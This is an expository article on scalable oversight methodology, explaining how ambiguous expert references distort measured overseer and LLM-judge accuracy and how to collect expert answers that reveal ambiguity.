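# Correcting Measured Overseer Accuracy When the Expert Reference Is Only One Defensible Answer

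## How overseer accuracy is measured, and what an ambiguous reference does to it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Developers now train language models largely through human judgement. People compare, mark or criticise a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they approve. This depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe scalable oversight as the ability to keep giving models reliable supervision after they reach broadly human-level performance. Most proposals use AI to help the human supervisor. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for and against an answer and a person judges between them.

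To measure an overseer's accuracy, researchers usually have the overseer (a person, a model, or a person working with a model) and an expert judge the same items. The expert's answer, or the combined answer of several experts, is the expert reference. The overseer's measured accuracy is the share of items on which it matches this reference. Oversight research still relies on scores of this general kind. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate.

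The count assumes that each item has one right answer and that the reference contains it. Some questions have several sound answers, and an overseer can lose credit for good judgement on those.

### Sandwiching studies and grading studies

Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching design in 2021 because the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet, and if they did, nobody could check the overseers' work. The design uses a task at which a current model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who check the result only at the end. These non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in when facing a more capable system, except that the specialists can catch their mistakes.

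Medical advice was one of Cotra's illustrations. As Bowman and colleagues retell it, a large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician could, along with much outdated or debunked material. The question is whether a group of people without medical training could get only appropriate advice from the model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians could then judge how well the group had done.

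The design has three roles:

- The expert evaluators have all the skill and knowledge that the task needs and judge in good faith. They serve only as a reference for the other two parties.
- The model has most or all of the necessary skill, but its operators cannot count on it to apply that skill as they wish.
- The non-expert participants understand the task and mean well, but lack some crucial knowledge. They have to do the task reliably with the model's help, and also to gain justified confidence that they are doing so.

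In the full version, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are satisfied. The experts then compare its performance with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts' model performs worse, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the cycle.

A grading study is simpler. The overseer marks finished work, and researchers compare its marks or verdicts with an expert's. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, human experts and an automated grader each gave a preference between a model's work and a human professional's, and the researchers calculated how often the grader agreed with the experts. They also calculated expert-expert agreement, the share of items on which two experts working independently give the same answer.

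How closely human graders agree with each other can change how an automated grader's agreement with them looks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a study of business cases, reports that automated and human scores were within ten percentage points of each other in 40% of comparisons, not far below the 46.7% for pairs of human graders. It also reports a correlation of 0.54 between automated and human scores, and the human graders' own inconsistency probably accounts for part of the gap between that and 1. For graded scores like these, reliability is the share of variance that would recur if equally qualified experts were drawn afresh. Disattenuation divides an observed correlation by the square root of a reliability to estimate what the correlation would be without measurement error.

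### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a small, simplified sandwiching study whose design shows where the reference comes from in much of this work. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. One was MMLU, a large collection drawn mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other was a reading-comprehension collection that Pang, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *QuALITY* (2021), with passages of about 5,000 words. Most educated adults can answer the reading questions if they have time to read the passage, but Bowman and colleagues allowed only five minutes, so participants had to rely on the model to find information in it.

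Ten people took part, five per question set, and each condition used 100 questions. Participants could chat freely with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, before choosing an answer and stating their confidence. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored very well without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on the reading questions), because the experiment was designed for participants who lack something the model can supply. The results therefore come from four people per set.

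| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did much better than either the model alone or they themselves did unaided. This is encouraging as a proof of concept, but it is weak evidence about any particular oversight method. The analysis included only eight people, and they saw the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer of a superhuman system would.

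No experts took part, which is the simplification that matters most here. Bowman and colleagues scored the participants against the labels that came with the question sets. They reasoned that researchers can reliably evaluate performance on a multiple-choice test without an expert if the test already has an answer key. They also noted a drawback, that without experts researchers cannot easily measure the best performance an expert could have drawn from the model.

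Another problem with an answer key is that it holds only one answer per question, so any other answer counts as wrong, even a sound one. A live expert reviewing the overseer's answer can accept it as sound even if they would have put it differently.

Ambiguity probably had only a modest effect on measured accuracy for these two question sets, because Pang and colleagues had screened the reading questions for it. They had three or five people read each passage without a time limit, answer the questions and rate them. Raters could mark a question as having two or more equally correct answers. Pang and colleagues used the majority answer as the label, and kept a question only if that majority was clear and most raters found the question answerable and unambiguous. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions, or 88.4%.

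Even after this filtering, when three new readers answered a sample of 367 questions with unlimited time, their majority vote matched the label on 93.5%. This is the "expert" figure in the table above, so the experts on the reading questions are these careful readers. (The 90% for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score.) The missing 6.5% could come from careless reading, bad labels or leftover ambiguity, and the accuracy figure alone cannot distinguish these causes.

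### Why the expert counts as an upper bound

Bowman and colleagues treat expert evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision anyone in the experiment can give the model, because the experts have all the relevant knowledge and make an honest effort to use it. So if a non-expert's verdict differs from an expert's, the non-expert is presumably wrong.

That last step needs the extra assumption that only one verdict is right. This holds well enough for an arithmetic problem, or for a reading question that has passed a filter. Bowman and colleagues list their reliance on unambiguous multiple-choice questions as a limitation of their results and call the setting relatively unrealistic.

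Much of the work that people want to oversee has no single agreed answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the correct answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Judging what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task. They point out that current oversight protocols assume that one person can judge each piece of a problem clearly and correctly, and they expect experts to keep disagreeing about some pieces. Yet for testing oversight methods they recommend tasks that are hard for a layperson to supervise and easy for a specialist, with the specialist's evaluation as the ground truth. This recommendation is compatible with their point about disagreement if the specialist judges whether an answer is sound, but not if the specialist's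 own answer becomes the key, since an expert may recognise several good answers and write down only one.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) describes experts who evaluate business proposals and have to weigh technical plausibility, novelty, need and the market. They can apply different but reasonable standards, so two experts will sometimes reach different verdicts even though neither lacks knowledge. Each may still be the best judge available, but someone who disagrees with one of them has not necessarily made a mistake.

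Some studies of open-ended work avoid this difficulty by fixing the target in advance. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked whether non-experts could steer a model to produce a professional website specification. They too call expert evaluation an approximate upper bound. For each of 37 cases, they built a reference specification from a real website, treated it as what the user wanted, and scored the finished document by the share of the reference's requirements it met. The users, mostly simulated by another model, had access to the reference, so it was fair to score the result against it. But a request to name the main flaw in a report has no such reference behind it, only its wording, which two competent people may understand differently.

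### Three causes of a mismatch

A reading is one way of understanding the question, the instructions or the marking criteria. An answer is defensible if it is correct under at least one reasonable reading, and an item is ambiguous if it has more than one defensible answer. A mismatch between the overseer and the reference can have three causes.

**Overseer error.** The overseer's answer is not defensible under any reasonable reading. This is what measured accuracy is supposed to detect.

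A **reference error** occurs when the expert reference is not defensible under any reasonable reading. The expert may have made a careless mistake, misread the instructions, or lacked the necessary knowledge, or someone may have copied the answer key incorrectly.

**Two defensible answers.** The overseer and the expert both gave sound answers, and the answers differ.

More than one cause can apply to the same item, since the overseer and the expert can both be wrong in different ways. If they make the same mistake, the item counts as a success.

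All three causes occur in practice. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a researcher checked an AI judge by hand on 30 parts of model responses and disagreed with it on 12. On review, five of the disagreements were the researcher's errors, three were clear misses by the judge, and four were borderline. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human annotator and an AI judge differed on three of ten transcripts, and the researchers concluded that the human had misinterpreted the marking criteria. Both checks are tiny, and in both the people who built the judge also decided who was right, so the proportions are weak evidence of how common each cause is. The checks do show that a human used as the reference can be wrong.

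How well the expert knows the particular subject also matters. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed their disagreements with a model's assessment and could keep their answer, switch to the model's, or attribute the difference to subjective judgement. They switched more often when the question was near their field than when it was squarely within it. This is consistent with less closely matched experts making more reference errors, but such experts may also be easier to persuade.

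In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) report a similar, large audit of MMLU, one of the question sets in the 2022 experiment. They had 14 experts re-examine 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole set contains errors. Their categories separate wrong answer keys, questions with several correct options, and questions too unclear to answer. The mix varies by subject. Virology was the worst, with faults in 57% of the questions they examined. About a third of the virology questions had a wrong key, and only 4% had multiple correct answers. The law questions assume American law without saying so, which means that an answer that is correct for another country can be marked wrong.

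Such faults can also change how models rank. On the virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th when Gema and colleagues counted every question and joint first when they counted only the sound ones.

### A worked example: 200 reports

Suppose an overseer reads 200 reports written by an AI system and names the main flaw in each, choosing from four options: a factual error, an unsupported conclusion, missing evidence, or a misunderstanding of the assignment. An expert does the same, and the expert's choice is the reference.

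Only one option is defensible on 140 of the reports, and two are defensible on the other 60. One of those 60 reports might misstate a growth rate and then recommend an investment that even the correct rate would not justify. Its "main" flaw is the factual error if "main" means the most clear-cut, or the unsupported conclusion if it means the most damaging to the recommendation. Experts split evenly between the two.

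To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the expert always gives a defensible answer, so there is no reference error. We also assume that the overseer gives a defensible answer 90% of the time in each group and chooses its reading independently of the expert.

On the 140 clear reports, the overseer gives the one defensible answer 0.90 × 140 = 126 times. The expert gives the same answer, so all 126 count as matches. The other 14 are overseer errors.

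On the 60 ambiguous reports, the overseer gives a defensible answer 0.90 × 60 = 54 times and makes 6 errors. Each of these reports has two defensible answers, A and B. If the overseer's defensible answers are A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, and the expert picks each with probability ½, they agree with probability q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½, whatever q is. The expected number of matches is therefore 27 out of 54. In a single run of the study, chance would typically move that number by about four in either direction.

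| | One defensible option | Two defensible options | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Defensible, matches the reference | 126 | 27 | 153 |
| Defensible, does not match | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Overseer error | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Measured accuracy is 153 ÷ 200 = 76.5%. The defensible-answer rate, the share of items on which the overseer gives any defensible answer, is (126 + 54) ÷ 200 = 180 ÷ 200 = 90%. Of the 47 mismatches, 20 are errors and 27 are defensible answers that differ from the expert's. A researcher who sees only the measured accuracy would conclude that the overseer is wrong on almost one report in four, when it is wrong on one in ten.

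Even an overseer that made no mistakes would not reach 100%, because it would match the reference on all 140 clear reports but only about half of the 60 ambiguous ones. The ceiling is the highest expected score that a specified kind of error-free overseer can get against a given reference, and here it is about 85%. One remedy is to replace the single reference answer with an acceptable set, the list of all answers to an item that will be credited as correct. Whether a study should do this depends on what its score is supposed to estimate, because sometimes the aim is to measure agreement with one particular expert.

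The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the overseer and expert choose their readings independently. If the overseer always chose the expert's reading, all 54 of its defensible answers on the ambiguous reports would match the expert's, and measured accuracy would be 90%. If it always chose the other reading, none of the 54 would match, and measured accuracy would fall to 126 ÷ 200 = 63%. The overseer makes the same 20 errors in all these cases. Training that taught it only which readings the expert tends to choose could therefore raise measured accuracy from 76.5% to 90% without correcting any errors.

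## Choosing what the corrected figure should estimate

In the 200-report example, the overseer's measured accuracy was 76.5% and its defensible-answer rate was 90%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a researcher has to decide which quantity the study should measure before correcting a score. There are at least four candidates.

### Four possible targets

The simplest target is agreement with the particular expert who wrote the reference. It suits an overseer that works for that person. If an assistant screens reports for an editor who makes the final decision, every difference from the editor's judgement wastes time, even when the assistant's view was equally sound. Measured accuracy already estimates this agreement, so it needs no correction for ambiguity.

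Researchers often use whichever expert is available and have no special interest in that person's answers. They then want to estimate how often the overseer would agree with a randomly drawn qualified expert. Let p(k) be the share of qualified experts who would give answer k to an item. An overseer that answers k scores p(k) on that item, and its overall score is the average across items. This score is directly comparable with expert-expert agreement, so it helps in deciding whether an overseer could take one expert's place on a panel. A study with a single expert estimates it poorly even with thousands of items, because that expert's habits of interpretation affect every item and do not average out.

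Most oversight research is meant to find out how often an overseer would approve bad work or reject good work. The defensible-answer rate fits that purpose best, but it is the hardest of the four to estimate because researchers need to know every defensible answer to an item, including ones that few experts would think of first.

Finally, a study can measure how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches the distribution of experts' answers. Researchers get the model's distribution by asking it the same question many times. This measure is useful when disagreement is informative, for example when an overseer has to estimate what share of reviewers would object to a piece of work, or decide which cases to send to a panel.

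A variation on the 200 reports shows how much these targets can differ. As before, 140 reports have one defensible answer and 60 have two. Answer A names the flaw that most damages the report's recommendation, and answer B names the most clear-cut flaw. Suppose that 70% of qualified experts give A and 30% give B, and that the expert who wrote the reference always gives B. Two overseers each err on 10% of the reports in each group. On the other 54 ambiguous reports, Overseer 1 gives A 90% of the time and Overseer 2 gives A 70%.

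We measure closeness to the experts' distribution by overlap. For each answer, we take the smaller of the overseers' share and the experts' share, then add these up. Identical distributions score 100%. The overseers' errors add nothing to the score because no expert gives those answers.

| Target | Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with this particular expert | 65.7% | 71.1% |
| Agreement with a randomly drawn expert | 80.8% | 78.7% |
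| Defensible-answer rate | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Overlap with the distribution of expert answers | 84.6% | 90.0% |

Overseer 1 gets four different scores for the same work. Both overseers make 20 errors, but their ranking depends on which score is used. On an ambiguous report, Overseer 2 reproduces the experts' 70:30 split, so it gets a perfect overlap score. But it matches a randomly chosen expert only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Overseer 1 gives the more popular answer 90% of the time, so it matches 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time.

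### Forced choices and response sets

Which of these targets a researcher can estimate depends on what the experts were asked. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this dependence for overseers that are language models rating another system's output, which it calls judges. "Rating indeterminacy" refers to cases where a person or model may consider more than one rating correct.

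The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two sources of indeterminacy: instructions that give too little context to infer what the speaker wants, and poorly defined concepts such as "stereotype". Either can produce what we call an ambiguous item.

Guerdan and colleagues compare forced-choice questions, where the rater picks one option, with response-set questions, where the rater selects every reasonable option. If the options are Yes and No, the three possible response sets are Yes only, No only, and both. A task is underspecified when it has more possible response sets than options, because some raters then hold a view they cannot express in a forced choice.

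The Yes/No task becomes fully specified if raters can also answer Maybe and are told to do so whenever Yes and No are both reasonable. Full specification is harder with more options. The question about a report's main flaw has four, which allow 2⁴ − 1 = 15 response sets, and a single extra option could not show which of the four a rater accepts.

Their model then describes how a rater arrives at a forced choice:

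1. The rater has a stable response set, the options they would consistently endorse when working carefully.
2. The rater may make a mistake, overlooking a reasonable option or endorsing an unreasonable one. The result is the observed response set.
3. If the question allows only one answer, the rater picks an option from the observed set.

For a single item, let θ\* be the list of shares of raters who hold each stable response set. A matrix E gives the probability that a rater with one stable set reports another, and a matrix F gives the probability of picking each option from each reported set. The shares of forced choices, O, are then

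O = F E θ\*.

So θ\* represents real differences in how people understand the item, E represents rater error, and F represents the effect of making people choose one answer. In the previous section's terms, reference errors enter through E, and F is one reason two experts who accept the same answers can still give different ones.

The model assumes that E and F are the same for every rater, which is doubtful for experts. In the example above, the expert who wrote the reference always picks B, and an expert who accepts both answers but cares more about consequences might always pick A. θ\* also differs from what is actually defensible. A stable response set contains what a careful rater accepts, so it will include any misconception shared by the whole profession.

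### Why forced choices do not show what experts accept

Suppose we ask many experts whether a report's conclusion is supported, and 40% say Yes and 60% say No. Even if none of them makes a mistake, very different states of expert opinion could produce this split.

| | Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Of those who accept both, share picking Yes | Total who accept Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
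| Real disagreement | 40% | 60% | 0% | – | 40% |
| Mostly ambiguous | 0% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Entirely ambiguous | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

Every row gives 40% Yes and 60% No. An overseer that answers Yes contradicts most experts in the first row, but every expert would accept that answer in the last row.

In symbols, let θ(Y), θ(N) and θ(B) be the shares of experts who accept only Yes, only No, and both, and let f be the chance that someone who accepts both picks Yes. The forced choices tell us that

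θ(Y) + f θ(B) = 0.4 and θ(N) + (1 − f) θ(B) = 0.6.

The three shares add up to 1, so the second equation follows from the first. Even if we knew f, we would have only one equation for two unknown shares.

Guerdan and colleagues prove in general that, without rater error, researchers can recover θ\* from O if and only if the task is fully specified. F has one row for each option and one column for each response set. In the Yes/No case, the column is (1, 0) for people who accept only Yes, (0, 1) for people who accept only No, and (f, 1 − f) for people who accept both. The last column is a mixture of the other two, so a group of experts who accept both answers can produce exactly the same forced choices as a group in which some accept only Yes and the rest accept only No. Any response set with more than one option causes the same problem. Recruiting more experts does not help, because it only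 makes the estimate of O more precise.

Forced choices still give a lower bound on the share of raters who accept an answer. If 40% pick Yes and there is no rater error, at least 40% accept Yes. But forced choices give no upper bound below 100%. Even a unanimous panel does not prove that an item is unambiguous, because all its members might accept a second answer and prefer the first.

Forced choices don't show how often someone who picks one option would also accept another. Guerdan and colleagues suggest estimating this from a small sample in which people answer the same item twice, once by picking a single option and once by marking every option they would accept. The estimate is then used to convert the remaining forced choices, which assumes that it applies to those items too. Their experiments used a single conversion rate for all the items in a task, and that rate could be badly wrong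 for some items if they are much more ambiguous than others.

### Combining the answers, and the measures that match

When several experts answer an item, researchers need to combine their answers before comparing them with the overseer's. Guerdan and colleagues describe four ways to do this, and the table applies each to the "mostly ambiguous" report above.

| Method | What it keeps | Result for this report | Matching measures |
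|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The most common forced choice | No | Hit rate, Cohen's κ, Fleiss' κ, Krippendorff's α |
| Soft | The share of forced choices for each option | Yes 0.4, No 0.6 | KL divergence, cross-entropy, Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| Hard response set | Every option that at least a share τ of people accept | Yes and No (for τ = 0.5) | Coverage, precision, recall |
| Soft response set | The share of people who accept each option | Yes 0.8, No 1.0 | Mean squared error, binary cross-entropy |

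Hit rate is measured accuracy against the majority answer, and the κ and α statistics adjust agreement for chance. The measures in the second row compare two probability distributions, so they suit the distribution target. Coverage measures how often the overseer's answer is among those that enough people accept. It estimates the defensible-answer rate if the accepted options are the defensible ones. Whether they are depends on τ and on how the researchers build the acceptable set.

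An overseer that answers Yes to this report therefore fails on hit rate and passes on coverage. Someone has to choose the target before anyone can calculate which result is right.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the mean squared error between the share of people who accept each option and the share of the judge's responses that accept it. This is sensible for the tasks they study, but it does not estimate the defensible-answer rate. Suppose a judge accepts only Yes on this report every time. Its squared error is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 1)² = 1.04, a very poor score, mostly because it did not also accept No. Yet 80% of experts accept the answer it gave. Coverage is the better measure for a researcher who wants to know how often an overseer is wrong.

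They also prove that two measures can rank judges in opposite orders unless one is a monotone transformation of the other, meaning that a better score on one always goes with a better score on the other. The proof shows only that such a reversal is possible for some judges and some human ratings, so how often it happens in practice has to be measured.

### Choosing a judge by the usual measure

Guerdan and colleagues tested how well a judge performs in use when a researcher picks it for having the best agreement score. In the final version of their paper, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the judges picked by standard validation with forced choices performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than those picked by their response-set method. The figure in the first version was 34%, from a single toxicity task with five models.

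A longer version with eight models covered toxicity, the quality of summaries and conversations, and whether one sentence follows from another. Guerdan and colleagues asked each model about each item ten times, with both a forced-choice prompt and a response-set prompt. They then tested how well the chosen judge matched people's decisions about what to allow or suppress (content filtering) and the share of outputs people found to have some property, such as toxicity (prevalence estimation).

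The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the human response sets had to be simulated. The researchers did this with a single number, β, the probability that someone who picked the negative option would also accept the positive one. If p is the share of people who call a comment toxic in a forced choice, the share who would accept that label becomes

p + β(1 − p).

If 30% of people call a comment toxic and β is 0.3, then 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 51% would accept the label "toxic". With a cutoff of 50%, the comment changes from non-toxic to toxic even though nobody has changed their forced choice.

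The models differed widely in how they resolved ambiguity, with estimated β ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries. Two models could therefore accept the same answers but give different forced choices, which is enough to make a measure based on forced choices misleading. For fluency, picking the judge that scored best on one version of KL divergence, instead of the least biased judge, added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same model came first on both an agreement measure and the practical one, so choosing between those measures didn't affect which model was picked.

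Choosing judges by mean squared error on response sets gave better judges than using the other agreement measures at every value of β the researchers tried. The results were almost as good when they estimated the conversion from a small sample of paired answers (100 according to the main text, 200 according to the appendix). Among measures that need only forced choices, KL divergence came close until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. But KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and the main text and a caption in the appendix differ on which order worked better. The first version recommended Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in either order.

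Guerdan and colleagues also simulated judges by adding random noise to the human response sets. Rater error had little effect on how reliably mean squared error ranked these judges. They point out that this is partly because, in this set-up, the differences between judges were unrelated to the raters' mistakes. If human errors push the reference toward one judge's habits, the ranking can reverse.

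In the first version's toxicity case study, hit rate ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first among the five models at every value of β. Sonnet's filtering decisions were also the most consistent with people's at β = 0, but Mistral Small's were more consistent from β = 0.3 upward. At β = 0.3, choosing Sonnet would have meant 34.5% lower decision consistency. Estimates of the prevalence of toxicity were even more sensitive to β. With the cutoff at one half, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the share of outputs that counted as toxic.

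The weight these figures deserve depends mostly on β, which nobody measured in people. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 0.3 is plausible because the two models closest to human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. But the other three models had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and the study itself assumes that people and models may resolve ambiguity differently.

The doubling may also be partly due to the choice of comments. A β of 0.05 only lowers the cutoff from 50% of forced choices to about 47%, so many comments must have been just below 50%. According to the longer version, the researchers deliberately selected comments with an agreement level between 0.2 and 0.5. If the first version used a similar sample, ordinary comments would probably show a smaller effect.

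The experiments therefore show that the usual measure can pick the wrong judge under plausible assumptions, but not how often this happens when experts check difficult work. The framework also covers only questions with a fixed list of options, so it does not apply directly to a judge that gives marks from 1 to 100.

### When one reading is binding

When someone with authority has already decided how a task should be interpreted, there is a good case for denying the overseer the credit we have so far given for a second defensible answer. A content moderator who applies their own reasonable idea of harassment instead of the platform's written definition has made a mistake. So has a grader who rewards originality when the marking criteria exclude it. People who rely on these decisions need similar cases to be treated alike, and they lose that if each overseer may choose its own interpretation.

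Crediting any defensible answer can also hide a failure to follow instructions. An overseer that sees several ways to read a rule and picks whichever lets the work pass could have a high defensible-answer rate and still be of little use. Guerdan and colleagues' first practical recommendation is to make tasks clearer by telling raters how to resolve the indeterminacy wherever possible, and to use response sets only where it is not.

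Suppose the instructions for the 200 reports had defined the main flaw as the one that does the most damage to the recommendation. Answer A would then be the only defensible answer on the 60 reports that used to be ambiguous. Overseer 1 would be correct on 126 + 0.9 × 54 = 174.6 reports on average, or 87.3%, and Overseer 2 on 126 + 0.7 × 54 = 163.8, or 81.9%. Both scored 90% without this rule, but the difference under it is justified because Overseer 2 ignores the rule more often.

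The rule also binds the expert who wrote the reference. That expert always gives B, so the reference is now wrong on all 60 of those reports. Scoring the overseers against it would put Overseer 2 ahead, by 71.1% to 65.7%, even though Overseer 2 is the worse of the two. A binding reading therefore justifies using a single correct answer, but the researchers still have to check that the expert followed the rule before treating the expert's answer as the correct one.

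The argument also depends on whether the overseer could have known the rule. If only the expert knew the required reading, or the researchers wrote it down after seeing the answers, a mismatch shows that the overseer failed to guess it. One reasonable test is to give a competent person exactly the materials the overseer had and ask which reading those materials require. The MMLU law questions that Gema and colleagues criticised for leaving out the country would fail this test. If "under American law" were added to each question, an answer that is correct only in other countries would become an error.

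Most written policies settle some cases and leave others open. If the definition of the main flaw settled 40 of the 60 ambiguous reports, the researchers could score 180 reports against a single answer and credit either defensible answer on the remaining 20. They would need to sort the reports into these groups before looking at the overseer's answers. Otherwise, they could treat one reading as binding wherever that gave the result they hoped for.

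## Collecting expert answers that reveal the ambiguity

To find out which items are ambiguous, researchers have to collect more than one expert's first choice, though not for every item. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the items.
2. Have several experts answer each one independently, without seeing each other's answers, the existing reference or the overseer's verdict.
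3. Ask each expert for a first choice, then for every other answer they would accept, with a sentence on how they understood the question.
4. Some weeks later, put some of the same items to the same experts again.
5. Have the experts or another specialist examine the disagreements (adjudication), and keep the original answers alongside the outcome.

None of the studies discussed below follows all five steps, which limits what their agreement figures can tell us.

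### Drawing the items

A random subset lets researchers estimate how common ambiguity is in the whole collection. If 30 of 100 items drawn at random from a large collection are ambiguous, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points.

Checking only suspicious items finds faults faster but cannot give this estimate. *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of AI models on bioengineering questions, selected 40 multiple-choice questions for review: 20 that every model had answered correctly and 20 that few or none had. It eventually withheld 21 of its 380 questions from scoring. According to the paper, when nearly all models disagree with the key, the question may be hard or ambiguously worded, another answer may be defensible, or the key may be wrong. The review provides little information about questions between the two extremes, which nobody re-examined.

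Statistical screening has the same limitation. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used correlations in models' right and wrong answers to flag questions for experts to inspect. Up to 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws, so the screening made good use of the experts' time, but that figure doesn't cover the questions that weren't flagged.

Researchers can add suspicious items to a random sample if they weight the results. The audit in *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test about online tutoring videos, combined 300 randomly drawn items with 60 high-risk ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 items, of which 100 look suspicious. If 60% of the suspicious items and 10% of the rest are ambiguous, the true rate is 15%. An audit of 50 suspicious items and 100 others would find about 30 + 10 = 40 ambiguous items out of 150, or 27%. Weighting each group by its share of the collection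 recovers the true rate (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%).

### How many experts to ask

Suppose 80% of qualified experts give answer A to an item, 20% give answer B, and both answers are defensible. Two randomly chosen experts both give A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both give B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. When they agree, the item looks unambiguous.

If a share p(k) of experts gives answer k, the chance that n independent experts all agree is the sum of p(k)ⁿ over the possible answers. The table shows how often a panel would be unanimous and so miss the ambiguity.

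| Split among experts | 2 experts | 3 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| 80/20 | 68% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

If 80% of experts would give one answer to an item and 20% would give another, it takes 14 experts to bring the chance of seeing only the majority answer, and so missing the ambiguity, below 5%. Few studies have the budget for that many, so most will misclassify some individual items.

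Two experts per item are still enough to estimate expert-expert agreement, because the share of items on which they agree is an unbiased estimate of it, however the experts split. But the number of items on which they disagree can differ from the number of ambiguous items, since two experts can give the same answer to an ambiguous item. If experts split 80/20 on the 60 ambiguous reports in our example, two error-free experts would disagree on only about 19 of them. A researcher who counted disagreements would conclude that about 10% of the 200 reports are ambiguous, when the true figure is 30%.

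Larger panels also produce more false alarms, because experts make careless mistakes. If each expert slips on 5% of items, all five members of a panel get a clear item right 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. At least one slips on the other 23%, or about 32 of the 140 clear reports. The same panel would disagree on about 40 of the 60 ambiguous reports even without slips. A large share of the disagreements would therefore come from mistakes rather than ambiguity, and researchers need the remaining steps to tell the two apart.

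### Asking what else the expert would accept

Asking experts for every acceptable answer makes small panels much better at finding ambiguity. Suppose that half of the experts who choose A on the 80/20 item would also accept B. Then 20% + 40% = 60% of experts would list B. The chance that two experts both omit B falls from 64% to 16%, and the chance that five experts all omit it falls from 33% to 1%.

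Experts who are asked to list alternatives may include answers they consider understandable but not fully correct. It is safer to ask which other answers they would mark as fully correct if a colleague gave them. Experts should give their own first choice before they see this question, so that searching for alternatives does not influence that choice.

When the task is to find a flaw, experts should say what the flaw is as well as give a verdict. Two experts who both call a solution "flawed" may mean different errors. An overseer who finds only one of these errors would match one expert and not the other, even though all three gave the same verdict.

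### Asking the same expert again

Asking an expert the same item twice shows how consistent they are. If experts slip on 5% of items and their slips scatter evenly over the three other options, they will give the same answer twice on about 0.95² + 0.05² ÷ 3 = 90% of items. So if experts match their own earlier answers 90% of the time but match each other only 75% of the time, some of the disagreement comes from persistent differences between them rather than carelessness.

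But repeating a question cannot expose the ambiguity if the expert interprets it the same way each time. The expert in the previous section who always chose the most clear-cut flaw would give the same answers again and look perfectly reliable. Only other experts' answers, or this expert's own list of acceptable alternatives, would show that the reports were ambiguous.

An expert may also change their answer without having made a mistake. Someone who accepts both A and B may choose A in March and B in April, so the repeat should include the question about other acceptable answers.

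| Pattern in the answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| An expert changes their answer and no longer accepts the earlier one | A slip on one of the two occasions |
| An expert changes their first choice but accepts both answers each time | Two defensible answers |
| Two experts differ, and each accepts the other's answer | Two defensible answers |
| Two experts differ, and each repeats their answer and rejects the other's | Different readings, or one expert is wrong |

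The last pattern is hard to resolve by counting votes, because the minority may know something the majority does not. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult academic questions, reports several cases in which one reviewer knew of a source, such as a decades-old paper, that was needed to confirm the answer and that others had missed. The experts' explanations help show whether they interpreted the question differently. If they did, both may be right, but if they interpreted it the same way and disagree about a fact, at least one of them is probably wrong.

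### GPQA: experts answering each other's questions

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is well suited to sandwiching studies because Rein and colleagues designed it so that people outside the field could not find the answers online. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts who spent over half an hour per question with web access got 34% right, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

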